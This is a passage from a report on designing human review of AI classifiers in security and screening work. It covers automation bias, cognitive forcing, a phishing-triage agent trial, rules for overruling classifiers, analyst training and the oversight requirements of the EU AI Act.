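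Highlighting can make a wrong label seem justified in the same way. The key terms a tool highlighted for Sandia's document reviewers did appear in the text, so checking for them did not reveal a wrong label.

Developers can test for this problem before analysts see the tool. They can take items whose correct label they know, have the system write reasons for that label and for a wrong one, and ask reviewers which label is correct without showing them the items. If reviewers do no better than chance, the reasons are equally convincing for both labels and can't help anyone spot an error. The interface should then link each statement to the log entry, sentence or part of the picture it describes, and leave out statements that have no such source.

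## Deciding when the analyst sees the result and who may overrule it

An analyst can catch a wrong "truck" label by looking at a sharper picture, but may never open that picture after reading the label. The designer therefore has to decide when to show the result and whether a person looks at every item. The table lists five workflows, from least to most dependent on the classifier.

| Workflow | What the analyst starts from | Analyst's time | Chance of catching an error |
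|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst judges first, then sees the result | The item alone | A full judgement of every item, plus a second look at disagreements | Good, unless she makes the same mistake |
| Result on request | The item alone, unless she asks at once | Depends on how soon she asks | Good only if she thinks before asking |
| Result shown at once | The item and the label | Short if she accepts the label | Lower, because the label influences her |
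| Classifier only orders the queue | The item and its place in the queue | Unchanged if she finishes the queue | Good near the top, poor if she stops early |
| Classifier closes some cases unseen | Only the cases left open | Shortest | None for the closed cases |

Much of the difference between the first three comes from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first estimate one sees.

### Judging before seeing the result

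Suppose there are two possible labels, the analyst alone is right 80% of the time, the classifier is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 items, they would disagree on 26, with the classifier right on 18 of these and the analyst right on eight. Both would be wrong on two items, so a second look at the 26 disagreements could in principle raise accuracy to 98%.

In practice the analyst's and the classifier's errors are often related, because a net over a launcher hides it from both. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye pictures, likewise notes that having a further reader settle disagreements can correct the AI's errors only when the human readers don't share them.

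*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on whether people should see an AI's rating before or after making their own judgement. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and judged how likely each was to be guilty. Half saw a fictitious AI's rating before judging, and half saw it afterwards. The rating fitted the statements for two defendants and contradicted them for the third. In both this experiment and the second, which was preregistered, wrong ratings reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw them before judging. However, each person in the first experiment saw only one wrong rating, always after two correct ones.

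Agudo and colleagues modelled the task on RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its rating first and press one button to confirm it or another to change it, so they never record an independent judgement. They reportedly disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The 3.2% covers all ratings, many of which may be right, so it doesn't measure overreliance. But such a low rate suggests that officials don't examine each high-risk rating closely.

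Analysts who judge first may cling to their first answer. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) reports that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's triage recommendations more when these matched their own judgement. If the analyst in the example never changed her first answer, the classifier would leave her accuracy at 80%.

One remedy is to have someone else settle disagreements between the analyst and the classifier. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's output, and a third settled any disagreement between them. If they decided not to call a woman back but the AI flagged her mammogram, two or three senior readers reviewed it with the AI's suspicious regions marked. A team searching for launchers could likewise review images that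 an analyst cleared but the classifier flagged. The extra work would depend on how often the classifier and the analyst disagree.

Radiologists more often choose between seeing the output after their own reading and seeing it alongside the images. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, reports that in several studies of chest scans, reading was faster with the output alongside and performance was only minimally poorer. That trade-off is reasonable for some tasks. But *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance* suggests that output shown alongside the images is also more likely to influence the diagnosis if the radiologist trusts the system, and wrong output can influence it too.

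### Making people think before they accept an answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think about a case before they can accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

The best-known test with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021). Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some people worked without it, and others saw its suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a confidence percentage. Three further groups had a form of forcing:

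- They made a decision, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- They waited 30 seconds for it while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

The researchers analysed data from 199 people. The table gives results for the choice of ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
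| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's error | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 points, but when the AI was wrong, people under forcing still did much worse than people who never saw its suggestion. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly. For the complete decision, which included the replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, but this drop was not significant.

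Forcing also left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the gain on those should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five percentage points. The averages imply that people with forcing lost most of this gain on the other meals, where they were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. Some people with forcing probably rejected correct suggestions. Forcing is therefore easiest to justify where accepting an error does more harm than rejecting a correct output.

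Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% among participants who said they enjoyed mental effort. Among the rest, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* suggests that professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate forcing better, partly because of the kind of people who do such work.

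Later results are mixed. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment that added a ten-second delay only when a participant's trust was high or low. When trust was above 8 out of 10, the participant had to wait after seeing the recommendation before deciding, which improved accuracy and reduced inappropriate reliance. When trust was below 5, the participant saw an "AI is thinking" message before the recommendation, which didn't help. A pause seems more useful when people already have a recommendation to check and would otherwise accept it quickly.

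*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest themselves. In one task, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected mistakes in short texts. Partial explanations led to less overreliance than no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People could check an answer directly in both tasks, and in such tasks it may be better to make checking easy than to make people work for it.

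*Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse, so designers can't count on the effect seen in the meal experiment.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out another weakness: an interface can withhold the recommendation and still provide evidence only about the option the machine ranks highest. An analyst who waits 30 seconds for "truck" and then reads three reasons for "truck" has seen no evidence about the alternative, "launcher".

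Forcing also takes time that analysts may not have. A 30-second wait for each of the 585 flags in the screening example adds almost five hours, and many analysts would switch to another window while they waited. A button they can press immediately may not slow them down at all. It makes more sense to require a first judgement only for the few items that could lead to serious action.

### The phishing-triage trial

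In the remaining workflows, the classifier determines which items people look at and when. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested these workflows with 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft. Phishing emails trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files, and many companies ask employees to report suspicious ones. Microsoft's agent labels each reported email as malicious or not and writes a short justification. Bono, the paper's only author, works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

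Each analyst sorted 25 real emails, five of them malicious. The agent had made no errors on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono added two to each analyst's queue by changing the verdict on one malicious and one harmless email and replacing each justification with one that fit the new verdict. The agent therefore appeared to flag five emails, four of them correctly, and to miss one malicious email.

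Bono assigned the analysts to three groups at random:

- The control group (52 people) had the emails in random order and saw nothing from the agent.
- The "aware" group (56 people) had the five flagged emails first and saw every verdict and justification. Bono told them that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.
- The "blind" group (59 people) had the same order as the aware group but didn't know that an agent had arranged it.

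People who completed the task in good faith were paid $35 to $85, with more for those who did best on speed and accuracy combined. They earned four times as many points for correctly identifying a malicious email as for correctly identifying a harmless one.

The next table compares how the aware and control groups judged the same kinds of email. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its figures show how analysts would have answered without them.

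| Email | Agent's verdict | Answer counted | Aware | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | Not malicious | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Not malicious (wrong) | Not malicious | 46% | 17% |

The last row is the most worrying, because aware analysts accepted 46% of the agent's wrong clearances, whereas the control group missed only 17% of such emails without help. Bono concludes that analysts did not "rubber-stamp" malicious verdicts. The third row supports this, although each person saw only one false alarm and the trial could easily have missed a difference of ten points. The analysts were much less sceptical of "not malicious" verdicts. In the letter searches at Sandia, people likewise caught wrong marks more often than missing ones.

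Analysts with the agent took 50.5 minutes on average to review the whole queue, compared with 56.9 for the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. (The paper labels the times as seconds, but they make sense only as minutes.) The aware group spent more time on each malicious email (2.8 minutes against 1.9) and seemed to spend less on each harmless one (1.8 against 2.4).

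The large gains come from a calculation in which analysts review only the flagged emails and the agent closes the rest, as the product already does. The table uses the collection's share of malicious emails, about 12%. It shows the result for an agent that makes no errors and for one that finds 80% of malicious emails and is right about 80% of the emails it flags.

| | Control | Agent without errors | Agent at 80% |
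|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "malicious" answers that were right | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Share of malicious emails found | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| F1 score | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Malicious emails found per minute, relative to control | 1 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

The F1 score combines the first two rows into one number. Bono's headline figures, 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute and a 77% higher F1 score, assume an agent that makes no errors. The agent's error-free record covers only 11 malicious emails. Bono says Microsoft's measurements on large samples are close to 80%, so the last column is more realistic. If malicious emails make up 20% of the queue instead of 12%, the speed gain falls to 3.1 times.

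With the 80% agent, analysts find fewer malicious emails than the control group does. They recognise 88% of the malicious emails they see, but they see only 80% of them, so they find about 70% overall. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimates the loss at four points and notes that it isn't statistically significant. But a trial of this size can't rule out a larger loss, and the estimate already exceeds the three points Bono had given as an example of an acceptable margin.

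### Separating the order from the verdict

Bono attributes 83% of the gain in speed to how the agent arranged the queue and 17% to its verdicts and explanations. He got the 83% by applying the same calculation to the blind group, counting only their work on the flagged emails, so it measures the benefit of leaving the other emails unread. An agent that correctly closes 82 of 93 emails leaves about an eighth of the work, so a large gain was almost certain.

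Ordering the queue, on its own, helps only an analyst who stops before the end. If she has time for ten of the 25 emails, she will open an average of two of the five malicious ones in a random queue. In the ordered queue, she will open the four that were flagged and have a one-in-four chance of reaching the fifth. Everyone in the trial finished the queue, so the trial did not directly measure this benefit.

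The order of the emails may also have contributed to the misses. Only one of the 20 emails after the first five was malicious, and people search less carefully when targets are rare. The aware group could have accepted the wrong clearance because of the verdict, the email's place in the queue, or both. The blind group saw the emails in the same order without verdicts, so its answers to these emails could separate the two effects, but Bono doesn't report them.

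### Closing cases that nobody has seen

Bono argues from these results that analysts add little by reviewing emails the agent classifies as harmless, because they will probably agree with it. However, the aware group caught 54% of the emails that the agent had wrongly classified as harmless.

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious. The 80% agent flags 120 emails and clears the other 880, including 24 malicious ones. The trial's error rates and times for harmless emails give three choices for the 880:

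| What happens to the 880 emails | Malicious emails caught | Harmless emails wrongly called malicious | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent closes them | 0 of 24 | 0 | None |
| Analysts review them and see the verdict | 13 of 24 | 120 | 26 hours |
| Analysts review them without the verdict | 20 of 24 | 300 | 35 hours |

Analysts who see the verdict while reviewing spend about two hours for each malicious email they catch, not counting the time spent on the 120 false alarms. A company might decide that this is too much time for ordinary phishing, but an agency looking for a launcher, or for an attacker who has chosen one particular employee, might well find it worthwhile. Such an agency could also hide the verdict, which catches seven more malicious emails but adds nine hours and 180 false alarms.

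If nobody opens cleared emails, an attacker who finds wording that the agent always clears can keep using it. The random sample that a team labels to detect drift should therefore include closed cases, preferably labeled by people who haven't seen the verdict.

### When people may overrule the classifier

Organisations often justify human review by assuming that a person will correct the machine's mistakes. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) tested this assumption in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*. They collected 1,640 statements about plans for the coming week from people who either described a real plan or pretended that someone else's plan was their own. They trained a classifier on 80% of the statements, using counts of different types of word, and tested it on the rest.

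Then 586 people judged 325 of the test statements on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). Some started from the midpoint, without the classifier's score. Others started from that score and could move the slider either freely or by at most ten points. The researchers averaged about three judgements for each statement.

| | Overall accuracy | Lies detected | True statements recognised |
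|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People free to overrule | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People limited to ten points | 67% | 60% | 74% |

The classifier lost its advantage when people could freely change its scores. They mostly moved the scores towards "truthful", which Kleinberg and Verschuere explain by the truth bias, the tendency to believe what others say. Handing over only the uncertain cases didn't help. For the 180 statements that the classifier scored between 0.40 and 0.60, accuracy fell from 62% to 55% after people had freely changed the scores.

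The ten-point limit protected accuracy mainly by preventing people from changing most labels. Even so, the share of lies detected fell from 76% to 60%. That is a serious loss in security screening, where the lies are the threats, even though overall accuracy fell only slightly.

A short formula shows what successful review requires. With *q* for the classifier's accuracy, *h* for the share of its errors that people correct and *s* for the share of its correct outputs that they spoil,

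final accuracy = q(1 − s) + (1 − q)h

Review raises accuracy only if

h / s > q / (1 − q)

When a classifier is 69% accurate, overruling it lowers accuracy unless people are at least 2.2 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. People who could overrule freely changed about 54% of wrong outputs (51 of 95) and 53% of right ones (114 of 215), so they had almost no ability to tell which outputs were wrong.

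The requirement varies too much between tasks for a general rule on whether people should have the last word. In the screening example, only 15% of flags are right, so *h/s* has to exceed only 0.18, and an analyst with modest skill will improve on the flags. Among the unflagged items, 9,405 are harmless and ten are threats, so she would have to be 940 times as likely to change a wrong clearance as a right one. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, that figure drops to 47.

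The deception study is also an unusually hard case for human review. Earlier research had found that people detect lies about as well as chance. The judges were not professionals, knew nothing about the people whose plans they read, and had no second source to check the plans against. An analyst looking at a clear picture of a vehicle has far better grounds for overruling a label.

In some tasks, being able to overrule a classifier doesn't protect people from its bias. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health crises. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men, even though they could reject the recommendation. They didn't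 do so when the same system gave descriptive flags instead. For the vehicle, the flag "possible launch tube" leaves the analyst more room for judgement than the recommendation "report as launcher".

### Reasons for review that don't depend on average accuracy

There can be good reasons to keep human review even if it lowers average accuracy, including legal ones. Agudo and colleagues note that existing laws and policy recommendations emphasise people's right not to be subject to a fully automated decision. However accurate the classifier is, an employee it flags as an insider threat should be able to explain her night-time logins to someone who can act on the explanation.

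Averages also come from past cases, so they are little help with a new type of camouflage, or with the one vehicle whose driver an informant has identified. They don't show whom the errors affect, either. A classifier can be right 95% of the time overall and still be wrong about most people who speak a particular language, and a reviewer who sees several such cases may notice.

These reasons apply only if the reviewer can change the outcome in practice. She needs time, relevant skill, access to evidence beyond the score and a supervisor who accepts disagreement. An official who has ten seconds and a "confirm" button satisfies a rule about human involvement but gives the person affected very little protection.

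Who may overrule the classifier can also depend on the direction of the change. Any analyst could reopen a case that the classifier had cleared, since the worst result is a needless check. But she might have to name a specific fact, such as a travel record, or get a colleague's agreement before dismissing a flag with severe possible consequences. This rule would counter a habit of assuming that cases are harmless, though none of these experiments tested it. The rule would have to cover only a few flags, because most flags in threat screening are false alarms, and requiring a second signature on all 495 false alarms would use up the time that analysts need for the 90 real threats.

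## Preparing the analyst through training and knowledge of the classifier's faults

An analyst who is allowed to overrule the classifier still has to recognise when it is wrong. Knowing the subject, understanding AI in general, or knowing the faults of her particular classifier could help her do this. Most of the evidence from security work comes from comparing people who already differ in expertise or AI experience, so it is hard to tell what a training course would change.

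### Nuclear experts and novices

After their letter searches, Sandia's researchers tried a task closer to nuclear inspection. Participants looked at photographs of real structures and decided whether each one contained a hyperboloid cooling tower, the narrow-waisted kind found at many power stations. Windmills, smokestacks and steam plumes served as distractors. One version of the task had no aid, and the other included simulated classifier outputs that were right 80% of the time. The novices were online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the experts were a few nuclear fuel specialists on Sandia's staff.

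Gastelum and colleagues report that correct outputs made both novices and experts more accurate, and that novices gained most when the aid correctly marked a tower. Novices misjudged more pictures with a wrong output than with no aid, both when the aid marked the wrong structure and when it missed a tower. Experts did no worse with a wrong output than without the aid.

The likely reason is that an expert can reject a box around a smokestack at a glance, while a novice who isn't sure what counts as a hyperboloid tower may accept it. Accepting the aid's answer is reasonable if the novice is right less often than the aid.

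The aid's overall effect also depended on the subject. Showing the aid raised accuracy on pictures without a target in the letter search but lowered it in the cooling-tower task, as *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML* (Gastelum, Divis and colleagues, 2021) showed. *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* (Divis, Howell and colleagues, 2022) concludes that developers should test an aid in the setting where people will use it, especially if the target is vague or hard to define.

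The result for experts is encouraging but weak. The researchers describe it as a small case study, and with so few participants, a real loss of accuracy might not show up in the data. Sandia's specialists may also have taken the task more seriously than the paid online workers did, in addition to knowing more about cooling towers.

Despite their expertise, the document reviewers in the study by Stites and colleagues missed more secret excerpts when a tool wrongly labelled them "unclassified". Expertise probably protects people mainly where it makes checking quick. An expert can recognise a cooling tower's shape on sight, but the reviewers had to compare a paragraph with a guide.

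Expertise is also narrow. Gastelum's team warns that an experienced inspector who meets unfamiliar equipment may decide more like a novice, and suggests different aids for different levels of experience. Someone who recognises every missile launcher may still need a colleague's opinion on a radar, so an agency should ask which categories an analyst knows rather than how many years she has served.

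### Military cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. They limited the public sample to people aged 25 or younger who had attended university, so that it would resemble the cadets.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They first did five practice rounds, with feedback and no time limit. Then they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. The first five were easier, and in some of the later ones a distinguishing feature was completely hidden.

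In each round, participants gave an answer. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the screen described the adviser as either extensively tested under these conditions or still undergoing testing.

The most interesting comparison between cadets and the public is in the easier rounds where the AI gave wrong advice, because participants could see everything they needed to reject it. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and AI background, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets changed to the wrong answer 8% of the time (uncertainty range 4% to 12%) and the public 18% of the time (15% to 21%). They also give lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, which seem to be shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where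 the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Skill at the task may also explain some of it. The cadets were right in 77% of the practice rounds and the public in 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. A person who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of the effect of skill, but five rounds measure skill only crudely.

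Timing is also a problem, because AI chatbots came into wide use between the survey of the public in 2022 and the survey of the cadets in 2025. The researchers reply that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That is a good defence of comparing the two groups' skill at the task, but a weaker defence of comparing their willingness to trust an AI.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still undergoing testing, but they treated human and AI advisers about equally. (The paper gives both 6.5% and 14% as the cadets' overall rate of switching, so the ratio is more reliable than the percentages.) The matched public sample did not respond clearly to either the adviser's testing status or whether it was human or AI.

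Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice was equally likely to be right whichever description came with it, so the cadets couldn't improve their answers by paying attention to the description. The result does suggest that people with their training will use information about how well someone has tested a tool, so it's important that the information is true.

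The experiment probably also understates the overreliance that would occur in daily work, because everyone had to answer before seeing the advice. It could not measure omission errors, the kind analysts make with unflagged items.

### How AI experience relates to reliance

The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an earlier study that used the same aircraft task. The sample consisted of 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The study's index of AI background combined each person's use of AI, familiarity with the subject and score on two knowledge questions.

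The relation between this index and reliance was curved. People with the least AI background were slightly more inclined to reject an algorithm's advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little background and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

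If the same pattern held within one person's career, a short introduction to AI could replace unjustified suspicion with unjustified trust. An agency that offers such a course should therefore check how the course affects reliance. But the study can't establish that courses have this effect, because it did not train anyone. It measured the background people already had, and people who know more about AI also differ in education, work and much else.

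The high scores at the upper end of the curve mostly reflected using AI and hearing about it, which is different from knowing how a classifier fails. The two knowledge questions made up a fifth of the index, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both correctly. Among the cadets, 33 of 236 did.

In the comparison with the cadets, AI background was not significantly related to following wrong advice after the analysis controlled for the other differences. This result doesn't contradict the earlier curve, because the analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall and covered a narrow range of ages. But it leaves the cadets' greater knowledge of AI unproven as an explanation for their better results.

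### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement, despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. It leads to underreliance, the opposite of overreliance. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

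Training can easily replace overreliance with underreliance. Suppose a classifier with two possible labels is right on 800 of 1,000 items. Before a course on AI errors, analysts accept 90% of its correct outputs and 60% of its wrong ones. The course makes them more suspicious of every output, and afterwards they accept 70% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. If they choose the other label whenever they reject an output, the number of items they label correctly falls from 800 to 680.

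| | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Right answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 720 of 800 | 80 of 200 | 800 |
| After the course | 560 of 800 | 120 of 200 | 680 |

Overreliance has fallen by 20 points, but the analysts now give 120 more wrong answers. An organiser who measured only overreliance would miss this increase and call the course a success. Whether the increase is acceptable depends on how harmful each kind of error is, as does the choice of a threshold.

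Kahn and colleagues report almost the same rate of algorithm aversion for the cadets (44.4%) as for the public (45.1%), and conclude that reducing automation bias doesn't automatically make people better at accepting good advice. This is plausible, but the figures are poor evidence for it. The researchers counted correct advice as followed only if a participant switched to it. The percentages also appear to cover all easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in only about half of those. If these were all real rejections, participants rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. Many had presumably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

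A better test of aversion is to give people the same advice under different names. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) did this with 57 master's students in computer science. The students read eight real reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre about software flaws and assessed how likely attackers were to exploit each flaw. Every report came with a recommendation of "medium" or "high", attributed either to a human analyst with over 15 years of experience or to HackHunter, described as an established algorithm with high accuracy scores. The researchers had reversed half of the recommendations so that they contradicted the centre's own ratings.

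The odds that a student disagreed with a recommendation were 1.9 times as high when it came from the algorithm as when it came from the human. For example, if students had disagreed with 30% of the human's recommendations, they would have disagreed with about 45% of the algorithm's. Yet they rated the algorithm's recommendations as no more biased than the human's, so a questionnaire about bias would not have shown the difference in behaviour.

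Students with some security experience had about half the odds of disagreeing with a recommendation, while experience with machine learning made no measurable difference. Students did not disagree significantly more often with reversed recommendations than with the original ones, and those with security experience were no better at telling the two apart. They accepted more of both kinds, so their lower rate of disagreement is not a good argument for subject training.

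This differs from the result for Sandia's nuclear experts, perhaps because the errors were harder to see. The Dutch centre adds up points for ten questions about a flaw, and a total of 27 counts as medium while 28 counts as high. A reversed recommendation could therefore be almost as defensible as the original. Van Gerwen and colleagues stress that their students faced none of the pressure or accountability of professional work, and they call the study preliminary.

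### Which categories the classifier confuses

Knowledge of the particular classifier is more specific than either subject expertise or AI literacy. Developers can provide much of it in a confusion table, which compares the true categories of labelled items with the classifier's labels. This invented example covers 1,000 vehicles:

| True category | Labelled truck | Labelled launcher | Labelled crane | Total |
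|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 760 | 16 | 24 | 800 |
| Launcher | 30 | 60 | 10 | 100 |
| Crane | 12 | 24 | 64 | 100 |

The classifier is right on 884 of the 1,000 vehicles, or about 88%, but an analyst needs the column for launchers to know what to look for. Of the 40 vehicles wrongly labelled "launcher", 24 are cranes, so she should look for a hook or a cable before accepting the label. The mistakes in the column for cranes are more serious, because about one in ten vehicles with that label is a launcher.

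Two classifiers with the same accuracy can need different briefings. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) describes an experiment on this possibility. People labelled blood vessels with help from three simulated models, which were equally accurate but differed in how well they recognised positive and negative cases.

The columns of a confusion table also depend on the base rate. If only ten vehicles in 1,000 were launchers, and trucks and cranes made up the rest in the same proportion as before, the share of launcher labels that were correct would fall from 60% to about 12%. A briefing should therefore use the mix of vehicles the analyst will see.

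The evidence that such a briefing reduces overreliance is only indirect. General statements about errors have had mixed results. Analysts in the phishing trial knew the agent's error rates and still accepted many wrong clearances, and Sandia's specific warning about missed targets barely helped. But those statements left people to work out for themselves which items to doubt and what to look for.

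A confusion table could make the check shorter, and the maze experiments suggest that people check more when checking is easy. An analyst told to look for a crane's hook can do so in a few seconds, while a warning that the classifier is sometimes wrong could justify rechecking everything or nothing. This is a reason to expect specific briefings to work better than general warnings, but none of these experiments tested one.

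### Where experts expect it to fail

A confusion table covers only conditions that occur in the labelled collection. Developers know what the training data lacked and subject experts know how the world might change, so together they can often predict failures before anyone has measured them. For a launcher classifier, they might predict failures caused by camouflage nets, snow, a new camera or a type of vehicle that entered service after training.

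Each prediction is a guess until someone tests it, for example by collecting 50 pictures of launchers in snow and counting how many the classifier recognises. If it recognises 12, compared with 60 out of 100 in the table above, the briefing can say that it finds about a quarter of launchers in snow. If it does as well in snow as elsewhere, the team should take the warning off the list, because analysts who keep seeing warnings about problems that never occur will probably stop reading them.

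The best evidence that people would use this information comes from the aircraft task, since both descriptions of the adviser referred to testing "under these conditions". Cadets gave less weight to an adviser that was still being tested. In Horowitz and Kahn's full sample, people were also more likely to change their answers when the adviser had been extensively tested. But the smaller group of young, university-educated people showed no clear response, so some readers may not act on a sentence about testing.

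An analyst who was told in a September briefing that the classifier does worse on snowy pictures may not remember it in January. The interface could show the warning beside each snowy picture and leave it out elsewhere. Where the classifier finds only a quarter of the launchers, she needs the warning most when there is no box on the screen, because the classifier may have missed a launcher.

### Practice on the classifier's errors

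Analysts can also learn about the classifier's faults by encountering them in practice sessions. They review items with the classifier's real outputs, accept or reject each output, and then see the correct answer, which operational work often doesn't provide.

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, supports the idea indirectly. It found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied. People who have seen an aid fail seem more likely to keep checking it. But varying an aid's accuracy during a task is not the same as training people beforehand, and the effect of one training session could fade during months of reliable outputs.

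Practice on errors can also cause algorithm aversion. Van Gerwen and colleagues cite earlier research in which seeing an algorithm make a mistake led people to avoid it. They caution that an error at the beginning could have a greater effect, so they varied the order of right and wrong recommendations in their experiment. A trainer might begin with a few correct outputs rather than the tool's worst failure.

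The proportion of errors is harder to choose. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, a session of 40 items contains about four errors, too few for an analyst to learn several kinds. Raising the number to 20 gives her much more practice, but she may then expect half of all outputs to be wrong. One solution is to start with a block that has many errors, so she learns what they look like, and follow it with a block that has the normal proportion, so she learns how rare they are. Trainers should tell her which block she is in. They should also include unflagged items that contain a threat, because a session of only flagged items would teach her to catch false positives but not false negatives.

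Training analysts only in the task may not be enough. The students in the threat-intelligence experiment had three hours of lectures, a worked example and two exercises on the Dutch scoring method, and 70% of them considered this sufficient. They still had trouble telling reversed recommendations from original ones. Their training covered how to assess a software flaw but included no practice on HackHunter's errors, so the experiment can't show whether such practice would have helped.

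Practice also goes out of date. When developers retrain a classifier, it may stop confusing cranes with launchers and start confusing buses with launchers. An analyst who learned the old pattern will check the wrong labels, and may trust the new errors more because they don't match the ones she was taught to suspect. Analysts therefore need a new confusion table and at least a short practice session for each new version.

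### What EU law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include some used in policing, border control and employment. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and decide not to use the system or to override its output. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

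The wording concerns what overseers understand and can do. Article 26 separately requires the organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A slide defining automation bias might count towards awareness, but a briefing on the categories the system tends to confuse, combined with practice, would be a more serious attempt to meet the law's purpose.

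These duties don't apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as those in policing and employment, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as machinery.

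The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A classifier that an army uses to search satellite images is therefore outside Article 14. The exclusion depends on the use, so the same software could come under the Act if a police force adopted it for a listed purpose. A company's insider-threat tool might also be covered, because the list includes some systems that monitor employees' behaviour.

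For military users, the closest equivalent to Article 14 is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a political commitment that is not legally binding and that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. The declaration, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, says that states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias. Neither the declaration nor Article 14 requires anyone to measure whether trained staff accept fewer wrong outputs.

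## Testing whether analysts use the results well

Analysts who accept fewer wrong outputs may also reject more correct ones, so a test of an interface needs to measure both rates on cases with known answers.

### The basic measures on 100 cases

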